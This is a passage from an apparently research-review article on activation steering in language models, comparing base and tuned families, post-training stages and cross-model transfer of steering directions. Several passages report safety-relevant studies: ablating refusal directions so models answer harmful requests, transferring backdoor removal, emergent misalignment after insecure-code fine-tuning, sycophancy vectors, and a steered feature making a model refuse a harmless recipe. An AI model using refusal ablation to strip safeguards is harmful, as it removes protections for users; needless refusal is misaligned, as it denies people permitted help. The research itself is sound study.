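Xu could compute an analogy vector in every base model, but the Gemma base models scored badly at every layer. Xu concludes that the direction exists in all the base models and that instruction data connects it to the model's output. On this account, Gemma 2's base models barely respond to the vector because their pretraining included no instruction data. Qwen 2.5's pretraining did include some, so its base models respond almost as well as the tuned ones. Llama 3.1 falls in between.

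### Is instruction data the cause?

The proposed order rests on three families, and it is unclear whether Llama 3.1 belongs in the middle. Xu lists its pretraining as plain next-token prediction, the same as Gemma 2's. If instruction data determined the score, Llama's base model should do as badly as Gemma's, but it does clearly better. Xu suggests that Llama's pretraining data fell between the other two, but bases this on the steering result itself. Gemma 2's extra normalization could also explain why its base models do worst.

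The scoring puts Gemma's base models at a further disadvantage. They scored about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the question, whatever the condition. Even with perfect scores for analogy and fluency, their overall score could not exceed

3 / (1/1.2 + 1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 2.43.

The tuned Gemma models scored between 3.04 and 3.22 without steering. The low base scores therefore mainly show that the base models do not answer requests, and Xu acknowledges that the two problems are hard to separate in Gemma.

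It is also unclear how much steering changed the scores of Qwen's base models, because Xu doesn't report their scores without steering. The steered 14B base model scored 3.05, but the tuned Qwen models scored about 3.0 without steering. If the base model would score about the same unsteered, steering barely raised its score. The small gap between the two 14B models is uncertain too, because the table's scores for steered models come from 100 development prompts. On the 300 test prompts, the tuned 14B model scored 3.78.

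Xu also used a measure that does not depend on the model following instructions: the KL divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. It peaked at 0.086 to 0.100 in the tuned Gemma models and never exceeded 0.018 in their base versions. This is better evidence that Gemma's base models respond less. But the tuned Qwen 2.5 32B had a value of only 0.004, which Xu takes as a sign that the direction was already connected. If a low value can mean either that a vector has no effect or that its effect is already built in, we cannot tell from this measure which is true of a given model.

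The maximum cosines fit Xu's account for Qwen (0.94 to 0.97) and Gemma (0.37 to 0.66), but not for Llama, which should be in the middle but has the lowest maximum of all. Each maximum is taken over all pairs of layers, of which Qwen 2.5 32B has 4,096, and the most similar layers may not be ones where steering works. At the tuned model's best steering layer, two of the three Gemma models have a higher cosine than any Qwen model.

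Steering gains among the tuned models do not follow the proposed order either. Llama gained least, and the ranges for Gemma and Qwen overlap. Qwen's gains may be underestimated, because its scores were still rising at the largest multiplier Xu tried. Gemma did best at a multiplier of 1, and its scores collapsed at 1.5 and above. Xu interprets this contrast as a difference in how the two families represent analogies, but the multipliers are not normalized, so the same multiplier may be relatively stronger in Gemma.

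The automatic scores also seem to understate the effect of steering. Fifteen people rated answers from three of the tuned models, and their average rating for analogy quality was 1.32 without steering and 3.16 with it. The automatic judge gave the unsteered answers about 2.7, so its scores rose by at most 0.8 for any of the three models.

### Hard to steer, or hard to prompt?

A base model continues text instead of answering requests, so a test designed for chat models can hide its abilities. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) demonstrated this for a form of sycophancy in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often the cue made a model abandon a correct answer.

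In chat format, post-training seemed to make four of six models more likely to follow the cue. In plain text, which both the base and post-trained versions can process, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers for the cue to change.

A little training changed this. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the resulting model followed cues at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

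Steering the base model without any training had a similar effect to fine-tuning. The steering vector was the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations just before the answer. With this vector, the base model chose the cued answer on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. However, the steered model was worse at answering questions without cues, and 45 of the 120 test items shared a question with the data used to compute the vector.

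These results suggest another explanation for Xu's findings. Qwen's base models may have learned to answer requests in general from instruction data, with no specific effect on the analogy direction. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune a Gemma 2 base model on a few hundred examples without analogies and repeat Xu's search. If steering then worked, it would mean the base model had lacked a general ability to respond to requests.

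Base models can respond to steering when the prompts suit them. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built vectors for character traits in OLMo 3 7B. They described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in some situation, rather than giving the base model instructions. Some trait vectors worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, but the humour vector barely worked even at the end. How easily a base model can be steered may therefore depend on the behaviour.

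The format of the test prompts made a large difference. A vector for evil, built from character descriptions, raised the average score by 11.2 points out of 100 when the prompts were also descriptions, 21.5 when they were dialogues, and 6.7 when they were stories. Two studies of the same base model could therefore report effects that differ by a factor of three because their prompts were in different formats.

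Showing that pretraining data causes the difference would require changing only the data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) uses this design. Its models saw different text in the last part of pretraining and then went through identical post-training, so any remaining differences could come only from the pretraining text. The paper measured refusals and general ability, not steering, but adding an analogy vector to models like these would test Xu's claim directly.

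### Truthfulness survives post-training better than refusal

Post-training often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, often with direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, such as correct solutions to maths problems. The OLMo models and Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe for Llama 3.1, have public checkpoints from each stage.

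*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two models trained from it independently with different recipes, Tulu 3's SFT model and Meta's own instruction-tuned model. The table shows how well a truth probe and a truth vector worked in each model, averaged over six sets of statements. A steering effect of 1 would mean the largest possible shift between answering "true" and "false". The last column shows how often each model refused harmless requests before and after its own refusal direction was added.

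| Model | Truth probe accuracy | Effect of truth vector | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 0.74 | 1% → 59% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 91% | 0.80 | 1% → 100% |
| Meta instruction-tuned | 93% | 0.76 | 0% → 100% |

Steering for truthfulness works almost as well in the base model as in the tuned ones, and the three truth directions are very similar. This is partly because each prompt contained four worked examples that showed the base model what kind of answer to give. Xu's prompts for the same base model had no such examples.

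Post-training changes refusal more. The base model has a usable refusal direction, but after post-training the direction works better and points a different way. Some of this change in direction may come from taking the three vectors from different token positions.

Later training stages seem to change the refusal direction less than SFT does. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that, in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the refusal directions after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning are all closely aligned with the final model's.

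Later training stages can still change how strongly a model responds to steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered OLMo 3 after each stage. Steering towards impoliteness became less effective after SFT, but steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only after DPO. Reinforcement learning made little further difference. Because they set steering strength relative to activation length, longer activations cannot explain the weaker response. But they kept the layer and relative strength fixed for each trait, so a stronger vector might have restored the effect.

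Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, showed less of this suppression after its own instruction and preference training, except for the trait "evil". Preference training therefore does not make every model equally resistant to steering. The two models also differ in their pretraining data and tokenizers, so the details of preference training may not explain the difference in suppression.

The final stage, reinforcement learning, has a clearer effect on how models respond to sycophantic cues. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong answer, and found that the increase was larger at the final checkpoint than at the DPO checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons within Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. They then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved its effect 61% to 73% of the way to the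 other checkpoint's level. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed how the model uses information it could already represent.

Their results also show that the post-training recipe matters when the base model stays the same. A cue's effect on the probability of the wrong answer was 0.15 to 0.16 smaller in Meta's version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the final Tulu 3 version, though it raised that probability in both. A comparison of Llama with another family could therefore give different results depending on which post-trained version it used.

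### Does the safety-tuning method matter?

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) is the most direct comparison of safety-tuning methods. It used three methods to train base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which combines imitation of good answers with preference training.

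All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from each other. In every family, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. Chance alone would make the same pair the most similar in all three families one time in nine, so this pattern is only suggestive. A simple explanation may be that a model about to reason and a model about to refuse are about to produce different first words, which could make their activations differ even if they classify the request the same way.

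The training method also affected which layers had the strongest direction. With ordinary SFT and ORPO, the direction's length relative to the activations peaked between layers 22 and 27 in Llama and between layers 22 and 30 in Qwen. With reasoning, it rose gradually in both. In Gemma, ORPO produced a peak in the late layers instead. If these differences carry over to steering, the layer that suits one training method may not suit another, even with the same base model.

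The next table shows how often each model, without steering, refused safe requests that only sound dangerous.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

ORPO produced almost the same refusal rate in every family, but SFT with reasoning produced very different rates, so the effect of a safety-tuning method depends on the base model. Steering experiments should also be interpreted with these rates in mind. A refusal vector can add at most 40 percentage points for a Llama model that already refuses 60% of such requests, but up to 99 for a Gemma model that refuses 1%.

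The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the training objective. ORPO requires pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for SFT.

Preference-training methods can also affect what a probe can read. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six of these methods to Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, which had all already been post-trained. They then trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the answers easier to separate, while PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen.

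The ORPO result probably reflects damage to the models more than the effect of preference training. On a test of general answer quality, Llama's score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10 after ORPO, and Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41. DPO is a better example of the effect of preference training, because it made the probes less accurate while leaving both scores almost unchanged.

### Imitation changes more than reward does

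Several studies find that SFT changes a model's internal representations more than later stages do. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the main patterns of activity in the small sets of neurons most closely associated with repetition and sycophancy through training. SFT changed these patterns substantially, while training on rewards mostly kept them but changed how often they occurred or how strongly they affected the model's output. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models trained from the same base. SFT quickly added many new features, while reinforcement learning changed fewer features and did so gradually. In safety tuning, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) finds that DPO moves activations less than SFT on refusals does.

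If this holds generally, heavy SFT should make a tuned model's steering vectors differ more from its base model's, and it could make two families with similar pretraining respond differently. But most of these comparisons use one training run per method, and two runs of the same recipe do not produce identical models.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this random variation is. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, and lists for each model the 10,000 strongest links between features that are active together in two layers. The distance between two models is the share of links on either list that appear on only one of them. The table shows these distances for short training runs of Qwen3 1.7B.

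| Training | Distance from base model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100 to 300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Only SFT moved the model clearly further from its base than repeated runs were from each other. The SFT result also held in Llama 3.1 8B. For DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a researcher with a single run could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the method.

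These runs were tiny compared with commercial training, so they do not show that preference training or reinforcement learning has little effect at full scale. A change in the links also does not necessarily change behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested whether the changed features mattered specifically after SFT and got inconsistent results.

### Reasoning models

Steering a base model can produce much of the improvement that reinforcement learning gives a reasoning model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning, without changing the base model's weights, and achieved a large part of the improvement that full training gives. In the last layer, the vector mainly made the answer more likely to start with a word such as "To" or "Step". *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) steered the base model with features that had changed during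 reinforcement learning and recovered about 80% of the improvement.

Both results suggest that the base models already had most of the necessary abilities, but at least some of the evidence comes from Qwen models. If Xu is right about instruction data in pretraining, Qwen's base models may be unusually responsive, and the same experiments might work less well on Gemma 2.

Fine-tuning on written reasoning also seems to reuse existing directions. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. It uses a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model, R1. The backtracking vector is the mean activation near places where the model backtracks, minus the mean activation over all its reasoning.

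*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) steered two such fine-tuned models on 50 new tasks. Adding vectors increased backtracking and expressions of uncertainty in both models, and subtracting them reduced both. The models may have responded alike because they shared reasoning data, but their base models might have responded alike too. Comparing each model with its own base on the same reasoning text would show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

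## Do different models represent a concept in the same way?

Models from different families seem to represent at least some concepts in similar ways, because a direction found in one model often works in another after a simple translation. It needs translating because two models can encode the same concept along different axes, as in the first section's rotated toy model. When the translation works, the families have more in common than their uneven steering results suggest.

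### Fitting a map between two models

The simplest translation is a linear map from the residual stream of a source model to that of a target model. To fit one, a researcher runs the same prompts through both models and records an activation for each prompt. If x is the source's activation on a prompt and y is the target's, the map predicts

y ≈ xW + b,

where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. Ridge regression chooses W and b to minimize

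sum over prompts of ‖y − xW − b‖² + λ × (sum of the squared entries of W).

The penalty λ discourages large weights that would only fit noise. W need not be square, so the two models can have different widths. The researcher maps a steering vector v to the target model by computing vW. The vector b cancels because v is a difference between two activations.

The rotated copy of the toy model turns every activation (p, q) into (−q, p). With enough varied prompts and a small penalty, ridge regression recovers this rotation almost exactly. The recovered rotation maps the flattery vector (3, 4) to about (−4, 3), the copy's flattery vector, although it is fitted without any information about which prompts involve flattery.

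### Carrying three tools between 11 models

Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea, using the 11 models from their refusal and sentiment experiments. The models come from five families and form 110 ordered source-target pairs. For each pair, they used a ridge map to transfer three tools from the source model to the target: the refusal direction, the sentiment probe, and a correctness direction that scores candidate answers and picks the highest. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds, which changed the prompts used to build the tools and maps.

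Their main measure, recovery, compares the carried tool with the target's own:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − baseline) / (effect of target's own tool − baseline).

If a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 92% with its own refusal direction and 47% with one carried over from another model, the carried direction adds 45 percentage points to the model's own direction's 90, so recovery is 50%. The refusal tests added both directions at the strength that had worked for the target model in the earlier refusal experiments. For correctness, the baseline was the accuracy from ranking answers by the model's own probabilities.

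The table shows how the results depend on the text used to fit the map. The "task prompts" resemble the prompts a tool works on (for refusal, harmful and harmless requests), but they are unlabeled and do not overlap with the prompts used to define or test the tool.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
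| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| 600 school maths problems | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, carried through the first map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

Once the map included reviews, the carried probes matched the targets' own sentiment probes, which averaged 89.5%. Negative recovery means the carried direction ranked answers worse than the baseline did. Random directions drawn in the target recovered only 1% of the refusal effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the carried direction's effect.

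For refusal, very few task prompts were enough. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions raised average recovery of the effect from 54% to 102%. Of the 500 runs with 32 added prompts, 97% recovered at least 80% of the effect, and the worst recovered 44%.

The text used to fit the map can also create an apparent difference between target models. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions alone, refusal recovery averaged 12% with Qwen 2.5 7B as the target and 81% with Gemma 2 2B. With task prompts, it averaged at least 97% for every target, and the average was the same within families as across them. Model size hardly mattered for refusal either. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B recovered 101% of the effect in Llama 3.1 70B.

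Armstrong and colleagues also tried to stop models refusing harmful requests by removing the refusal direction from every layer. Task prompts helped less here, raising recovery from 71% to 82%. A direction estimated at one depth may not suit other depths. When they transferred a separate direction for each layer, recovery reached 101% of what the target model's own layer-specific directions achieved.

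In Phi-3-mini, unlike the other models, task prompts made the single carried direction worse at removing refusal. The maps use activations scaled to length 1, and Phi-3-mini's own direction also fails when computed from scaled activations. It leaves 81% of harmful requests refused, compared with 13% when computed from unscaled activations. Without this check, Phi-3-mini might seem to represent refusal differently from the other models.

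### Why the map's training text matters

A map can transfer a direction only if the source model's activations varied along that direction in the data used to fit the map. School maths problems are all harmless, so they provide almost no information about how the direction separating harmful from harmless requests in one model corresponds to the one in another. The ridge penalty then pushes the map's weights for that direction towards zero.

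Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score. Suppose the two models really are related by y = xA + b, plus noise. The target's own direction is then δA on average, where δ is the source's difference of means. The fitted map carries δ to (δS)A on average, where S is the shrinkage caused by the penalty. Along each principal direction of the training activations, S keeps the fraction s/(s + λ), where s is the total squared variation in that direction. The coverage score is the length of what remains divided by the original length:

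c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖.

In the toy model, suppose λ = 1 and the training prompts' squared variation is 99 along the first axis and 0 along the second. The map keeps 99% of the flattery vector's first entry and none of its second, so (3, 4) shrinks to (2.97, 0), and c is 0.59. After rotation, the carried vector is (0, 2.97), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with the copy's own vector, (−4, 3).

If we add a few prompts that vary along the second axis, with a squared variation of 9, the map keeps 90% of the second entry and c rises to 0.93. The carried vector becomes (−3.6, 2.97), and its cosine with the copy's own vector is 0.999. A few well-chosen prompts can therefore repair a map, as they did for refusal.

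Armstrong and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If θ is the angle between the expected carried direction and the target's expected own direction, then

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²).

The factor κ is at least 1 and grows if the relationship between the models shrinks this direction much more than others. Full coverage means no error in direction, but incomplete coverage can cause a larger error in one pair of models than in another. The proof assumes that the relationship is linear in the region the prompts cover. In a check of this assumption, separate maps fitted to small neighbourhoods of prompts predicted the target's activations little or no better than one overall map.

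Coverage predicts recovery, with a rank correlation across all pairs, maps and seeds of 0.67 for refusal, about 0.7 for correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal directions with a coverage score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

The score depends on the activations a tool uses, and text on the right subject may not produce them. The map fitted on the ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the ARC gain, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the ordinary prompts had no candidate answers.

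Coverage is much more useful for comparing maps than for comparing models. When every pair used ordinary questions, coverage had almost no correlation with refusal recovery (−0.05), so it could not be used to predict which pairs would transfer well. Coverage is also hard to compare between tools. With ordinary questions, average coverage was higher for refusal (0.88) than for TruthfulQA (0.64), but recovery was lower for refusal.

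### What does 102% recovery show?

A recovery of 102% means that the carried direction works about as well as the target's own, which may not be very well. Llama 3.2 1B's own direction made it refuse only 53% of harmless prompts, so with full recovery it would still answer almost half of them. Carried sentiment probes did better than Qwen 2.5 1.5B's own, which was unusually weak. For refusal and correctness, Armstrong and colleagues excluded targets whose own tool had too little effect, including Mistral 7B for refusal. This avoids misleading ratios, such as a recovery of 250% when a target's own tool adds 2 points and the carried one adds 5. But it also leaves models that seem hard to steer with their own vectors out of the average.

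*VERS* (2026) shows that a target model's own difference-of-means vector can be a weak standard for comparison. The paper takes a direction that shortens reasoning in a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model, built by a different method, and maps it into three larger models. The mapped direction saved 30% to 35% of tokens, more than a difference-of-means vector computed and tuned in each larger model. A random direction put through the same maps made the reasoning longer. Larger models can therefore respond well to a direction that difference of means does not find.

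Recovery can also depend on steering strength. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) shows this for a similar ratio, which compares a vector's effect on a model acting as a tool-using agent with its effect in ordinary chat. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. Armstrong and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing refusal over all their strengths, using one seed. Recovery was 95% with task prompts and 67% without them. This gap between the maps was smaller than at a single strength but still large.

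The refusal result is also limited evidence that two models are similar more widely. If both separate harmful from harmless requests, a map fitted on such requests would learn to turn the difference in one model into the difference in the other, even if the models had nothing else in common. High recovery with task prompts therefore shows that both models draw the same distinction along a direction, but not that they organize other concepts around it in the same way. The 54% recovery from ordinary questions is lower but better evidence of wider similarity, because that map was not fitted on the harmful requests.

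The same 16 harmful and 16 harmless task prompts are also enough to build a refusal direction in the target model itself. A difference-of-means direction computed from them recovered 97% of the effect, so transferring a direction from another model saves no work.

The correctness results are stronger evidence because the right answers are not marked in unlabelled data. With 200 unlabelled questions, the direction carried over from the source model recovered 88% of the ARC gain. The direction along which the candidate answers varied most in the target model's own activations, computed from the same questions, did worse than the baseline. The map must therefore have preserved a distinction that was not obvious in the target's activations.

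### Does coverage explain failed transfers?

Low coverage is a good explanation for one failure within a single family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on general internet text. In model stitching, one model processes the text up to some layer, a map translates its activations, and a second model finishes the computation. With the 9B model first, the prediction error was 8% higher than for the 2B model alone. With the 2B model first, it was 39% higher than for the 9B model alone.

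Chen and colleagues then took vectors that make one model answer in another language and applied them to a different model. The vectors worked on average but failed for some languages. The researchers divided each transferred vector's success rate by that of the target model's own vector, and the ratios clustered near 0 and 1.

If the target model's own vector works for a language but the transferred vector does not, the problem is probably the map between the models. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, as we would expect if the text used to fit the map contained too little of the rarer languages for it to learn their directions. Adding a few sentences in each language and refitting the map would test this explanation. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) had more success transferring refusal and the removal of backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted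 behaviour, in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. They fitted their maps on data from each task, which probably helped the maps learn the relevant directions.

It is less clear whether coverage explains why small models did worse in a study by Agarwal (2026). As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters but less well in smaller ones. According to Pinto, Agarwal measured success by a win rate at a chosen steering strength, so the results might differ at other strengths.

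Armstrong and colleagues found no such limit for refusal in their own experiments, where the two smallest targets, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters, had recoveries of 97% and 102%. But small sources did worse on ARC, even with task prompts. Recovery from the two smallest sources ranged from −25% to 89% across targets, while every larger source recovered at least 86%. Larger sources also had higher coverage on ARC, so coverage could explain part of an effect of size. Computing the coverage score for Agarwal's maps would show whether it explains part of the effect there.

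Coverage does not explain the most serious contrary result. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models (Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Ministral 3 3B) on insecure code, which can make models misbehave on unrelated prompts. To measure the change, Syed counted how many answers to 115 prompts contained out-of-place code. The steering vector was the fine-tuned model's mean last-layer activation minus the original model's.

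Subtracting a model's own vector removed the code from 21 to 51 answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, but in Gemma their effect depended on the random seed. Syed then used ridge maps to transfer the vectors between models. In six of the 12 ordered pairs, the transferred vector clearly reduced the number of answers containing the code, by 13 to 46. But in all six, at least one control vector had at least half the effect of the transferred one, so the effect was not specific to the transferred direction.

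Vector length is a more likely explanation than low coverage, which would weaken or misdirect a carried vector but would not make random vectors more effective. In Llama, random vectors matched to the length of the model's own vector changed at most two answers, but random vectors matched to the length of the one carried from Qwen had at least half of that vector's effect on 46 answers. Both tests used the same model and layer, so the carried vector was probably longer, and long enough for a vector of that length in almost any direction to disrupt the output. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the carried, native and random directions at the same strength.

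Coverage may still have been a problem in Syed's experiment. The vector represents a difference between two versions of a model on the same prompts, so a map fitted on activations from only one version might not cover it. Repeating the experiment with activations from both versions, and scaling every vector to the length of the target model's own vector, would separate the two problems.

A direction carried from one model to another can also work for reading but not for steering. The direction carried from Ministral to Qwen distinguished the original and fine-tuned versions of Qwen with 85% accuracy, but subtracting it removed code from only one answer.

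### Is the geometry the same too?

A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so successful transfer does not show that distances and angles are alike in the two models. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) use a stricter comparison that doesn't require fitting a map. They give every model the same 300 "anchor" prompts and describe a direction by its cosine with each anchor's activation, after subtracting the mean anchor activation. If two models have the same geometry, a concept should have similar cosines in both, even if one model's activations are rotated relative to the other's.

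One study compared ten directions, including refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, in five model families. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, descriptions of the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Between Gemma 2 and those four, the average was 0.19. The study also tested each family with a classifier trained on the others, which had to identify which of ten categories a prompt belonged to. Its accuracy was 80% to 86% in the first four families but only 16% in Gemma 2, compared with 10% for guessing. The categories mostly came from different datasets, so the high scores may partly reflect differences in subject and style.

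Stretching could explain why Gemma had a poor result even though ridge maps successfully carried tools to and from Gemma 2 9B as well as to other models. Suppose two anchors point along the axes of the toy model. The flattery vector (3, 4) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with them. If another model stretches the first axis tenfold, the vector becomes (30, 4) and the cosines become 0.99 and 0.13. The concept now looks different relative to the anchors, but a linear map could undo the stretching exactly. If this happens in Gemma, which nobody has shown, then Gemma encodes the same distinctions in different proportions.

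When models have similar geometry, anchors can be enough to transfer a steering vector between them. Kim and Han averaged the descriptions from the other four families, then used Mistral 7B's activations on the anchors to convert the average into a steering vector for that model. Changing the steering coefficient from −5 to +5 raised the refusal rate by 22 to 46 percentage points on three test sets, while a random direction had little effect.

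Overall measures of similarity give conflicting results. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs, with 1 meaning the same arrangement up to rotation and overall scale. Armstrong and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.87 within families and 0.82 across them. The forum post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* uses a version of CKA that corrects for an upward bias in small samples, and reports a maximum of 0.91 between two Llama models but only about 0.2 across families.

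That bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because CKA fell to about 0.01 when Armstrong and colleagues shuffled the prompts between models. The choice of prompts may matter more. They came from nine very different sources, including maths, law and code, and any two competent models will probably place text from such different sources far apart. A high score could therefore reflect similarity in how the models represent broad subjects more than individual concepts.

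### Features found in only one model

Some directions may have no counterpart in another model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for such directions by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features from both models' activations on the same text. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so a feature in Qwen's part can help reconstruct only Qwen's activations.

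A comparison of Qwen and Llama found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Communist Party feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. A second comparison found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening that feature made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds.

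Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared part of the dictionary to transfer a steering vector. They rebuilt Llama's sycophancy vector in Qwen from the shared features most similar to it, and the rebuilt vector made Qwen sycophantic too. The two models can therefore share a direction for one behaviour but not for another.

A feature in one model's part of the dictionary may not be exclusive to that model. In a test on artificial data with known exclusive features, the new crosscoder found more of them than a standard one but usually produced more false positives. The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs on Llama and Qwen, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. Most features labelled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

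Jiralerspong and Bricken checked each feature by using a separately fitted linear map to transfer it to the other model, then steering both models. Another language model rated how similar the effects were. The main political and copyright features all received the highest possible score for exclusivity. The test found no direction in Llama matching alignment with the Communist Party, but Llama may still have the concept.

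The coverage results suggest that the exclusivity score may be high because the text used to fit the map contained little about Chinese politics. The map could then fail to carry the feature even if Llama had a matching direction. Adding unlabelled prompts about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tiananmen Square to that text would make the test fairer. If the carried feature still had no effect on Llama at a range of layers and strengths, that would be much stronger evidence that the two models represent the subject differently.

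## Can one predict where steering will work?

Several measurements can predict which concepts a steering vector will work for, and some can predict which layer to use. Only predicting which models will be easy to steer would directly help explain the differences between families, and there is no good evidence yet that any of these measurements can do that.

### Looking for the answer with the logit lens

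Billa proposes a measure that requires no steering and no training. It uses the logit lens:

1. The researcher writes prompts that each have a known one-token answer, such as "2 + 5 = ".
2. At every layer, the researcher passes the activation at the end of each prompt through the model's output layer.
3. The layer's score is the share of prompts for which the right answer is already the most likely token.
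4. The researcher steers at the layer with the highest score.

On arithmetic prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the score is zero up to layer 19, rises to 0.26 at layer 21 and 0.69 at layer 23, and falls somewhat in the last two layers. To test whether layer 23 is a good place to steer, Billa built a vector for the answer "9" by subtracting the mean activation on prompts with other answers from the mean on prompts with that answer. Adding the vector at layer 23 raised the probability of "9" on the other prompts by 0.13, more than at any other layer.

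Applying the output layer to a steering vector shows which tokens the vector favours. Near the end of the model, few layers remain to change the vector, so adding it raises the probability of those tokens almost directly. The lens score is high where activations are already in the form that the output layer uses.

Steering at the middle layer, a common default, failed in both models where Billa tried to replace the answer "London" with "Paris". At layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the lens score was zero and steering left the text unchanged. Steering at layer 22 made Gemma place Big Ben in Paris, and steering at layer 13 made OLMo name Paris as the capital of England.

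Most of this improvement may come from steering late. On five sets of prompts in Gemma 2 2B, always steering at the next-to-last layer achieved 79% to 100% of the best possible effect. The lens score did slightly better, with at least 99.6%, but only because Billa excluded the last layer. Without that exclusion, the rule for geography prompts picks the last layer, where steering does almost nothing. The score does contain some information beyond depth, since its pooled correlation with the steering effect across Gemma's layers was 0.78, and the partial correlation was 0.51 after controlling for depth.

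The refusal experiments with Llama models showed that late layers do not suit every behaviour. Billa also steered refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, and steering worked from the middle layer onwards. But that test replaced the lens score with a measure of how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the lens score predicts where steering refusal will work.

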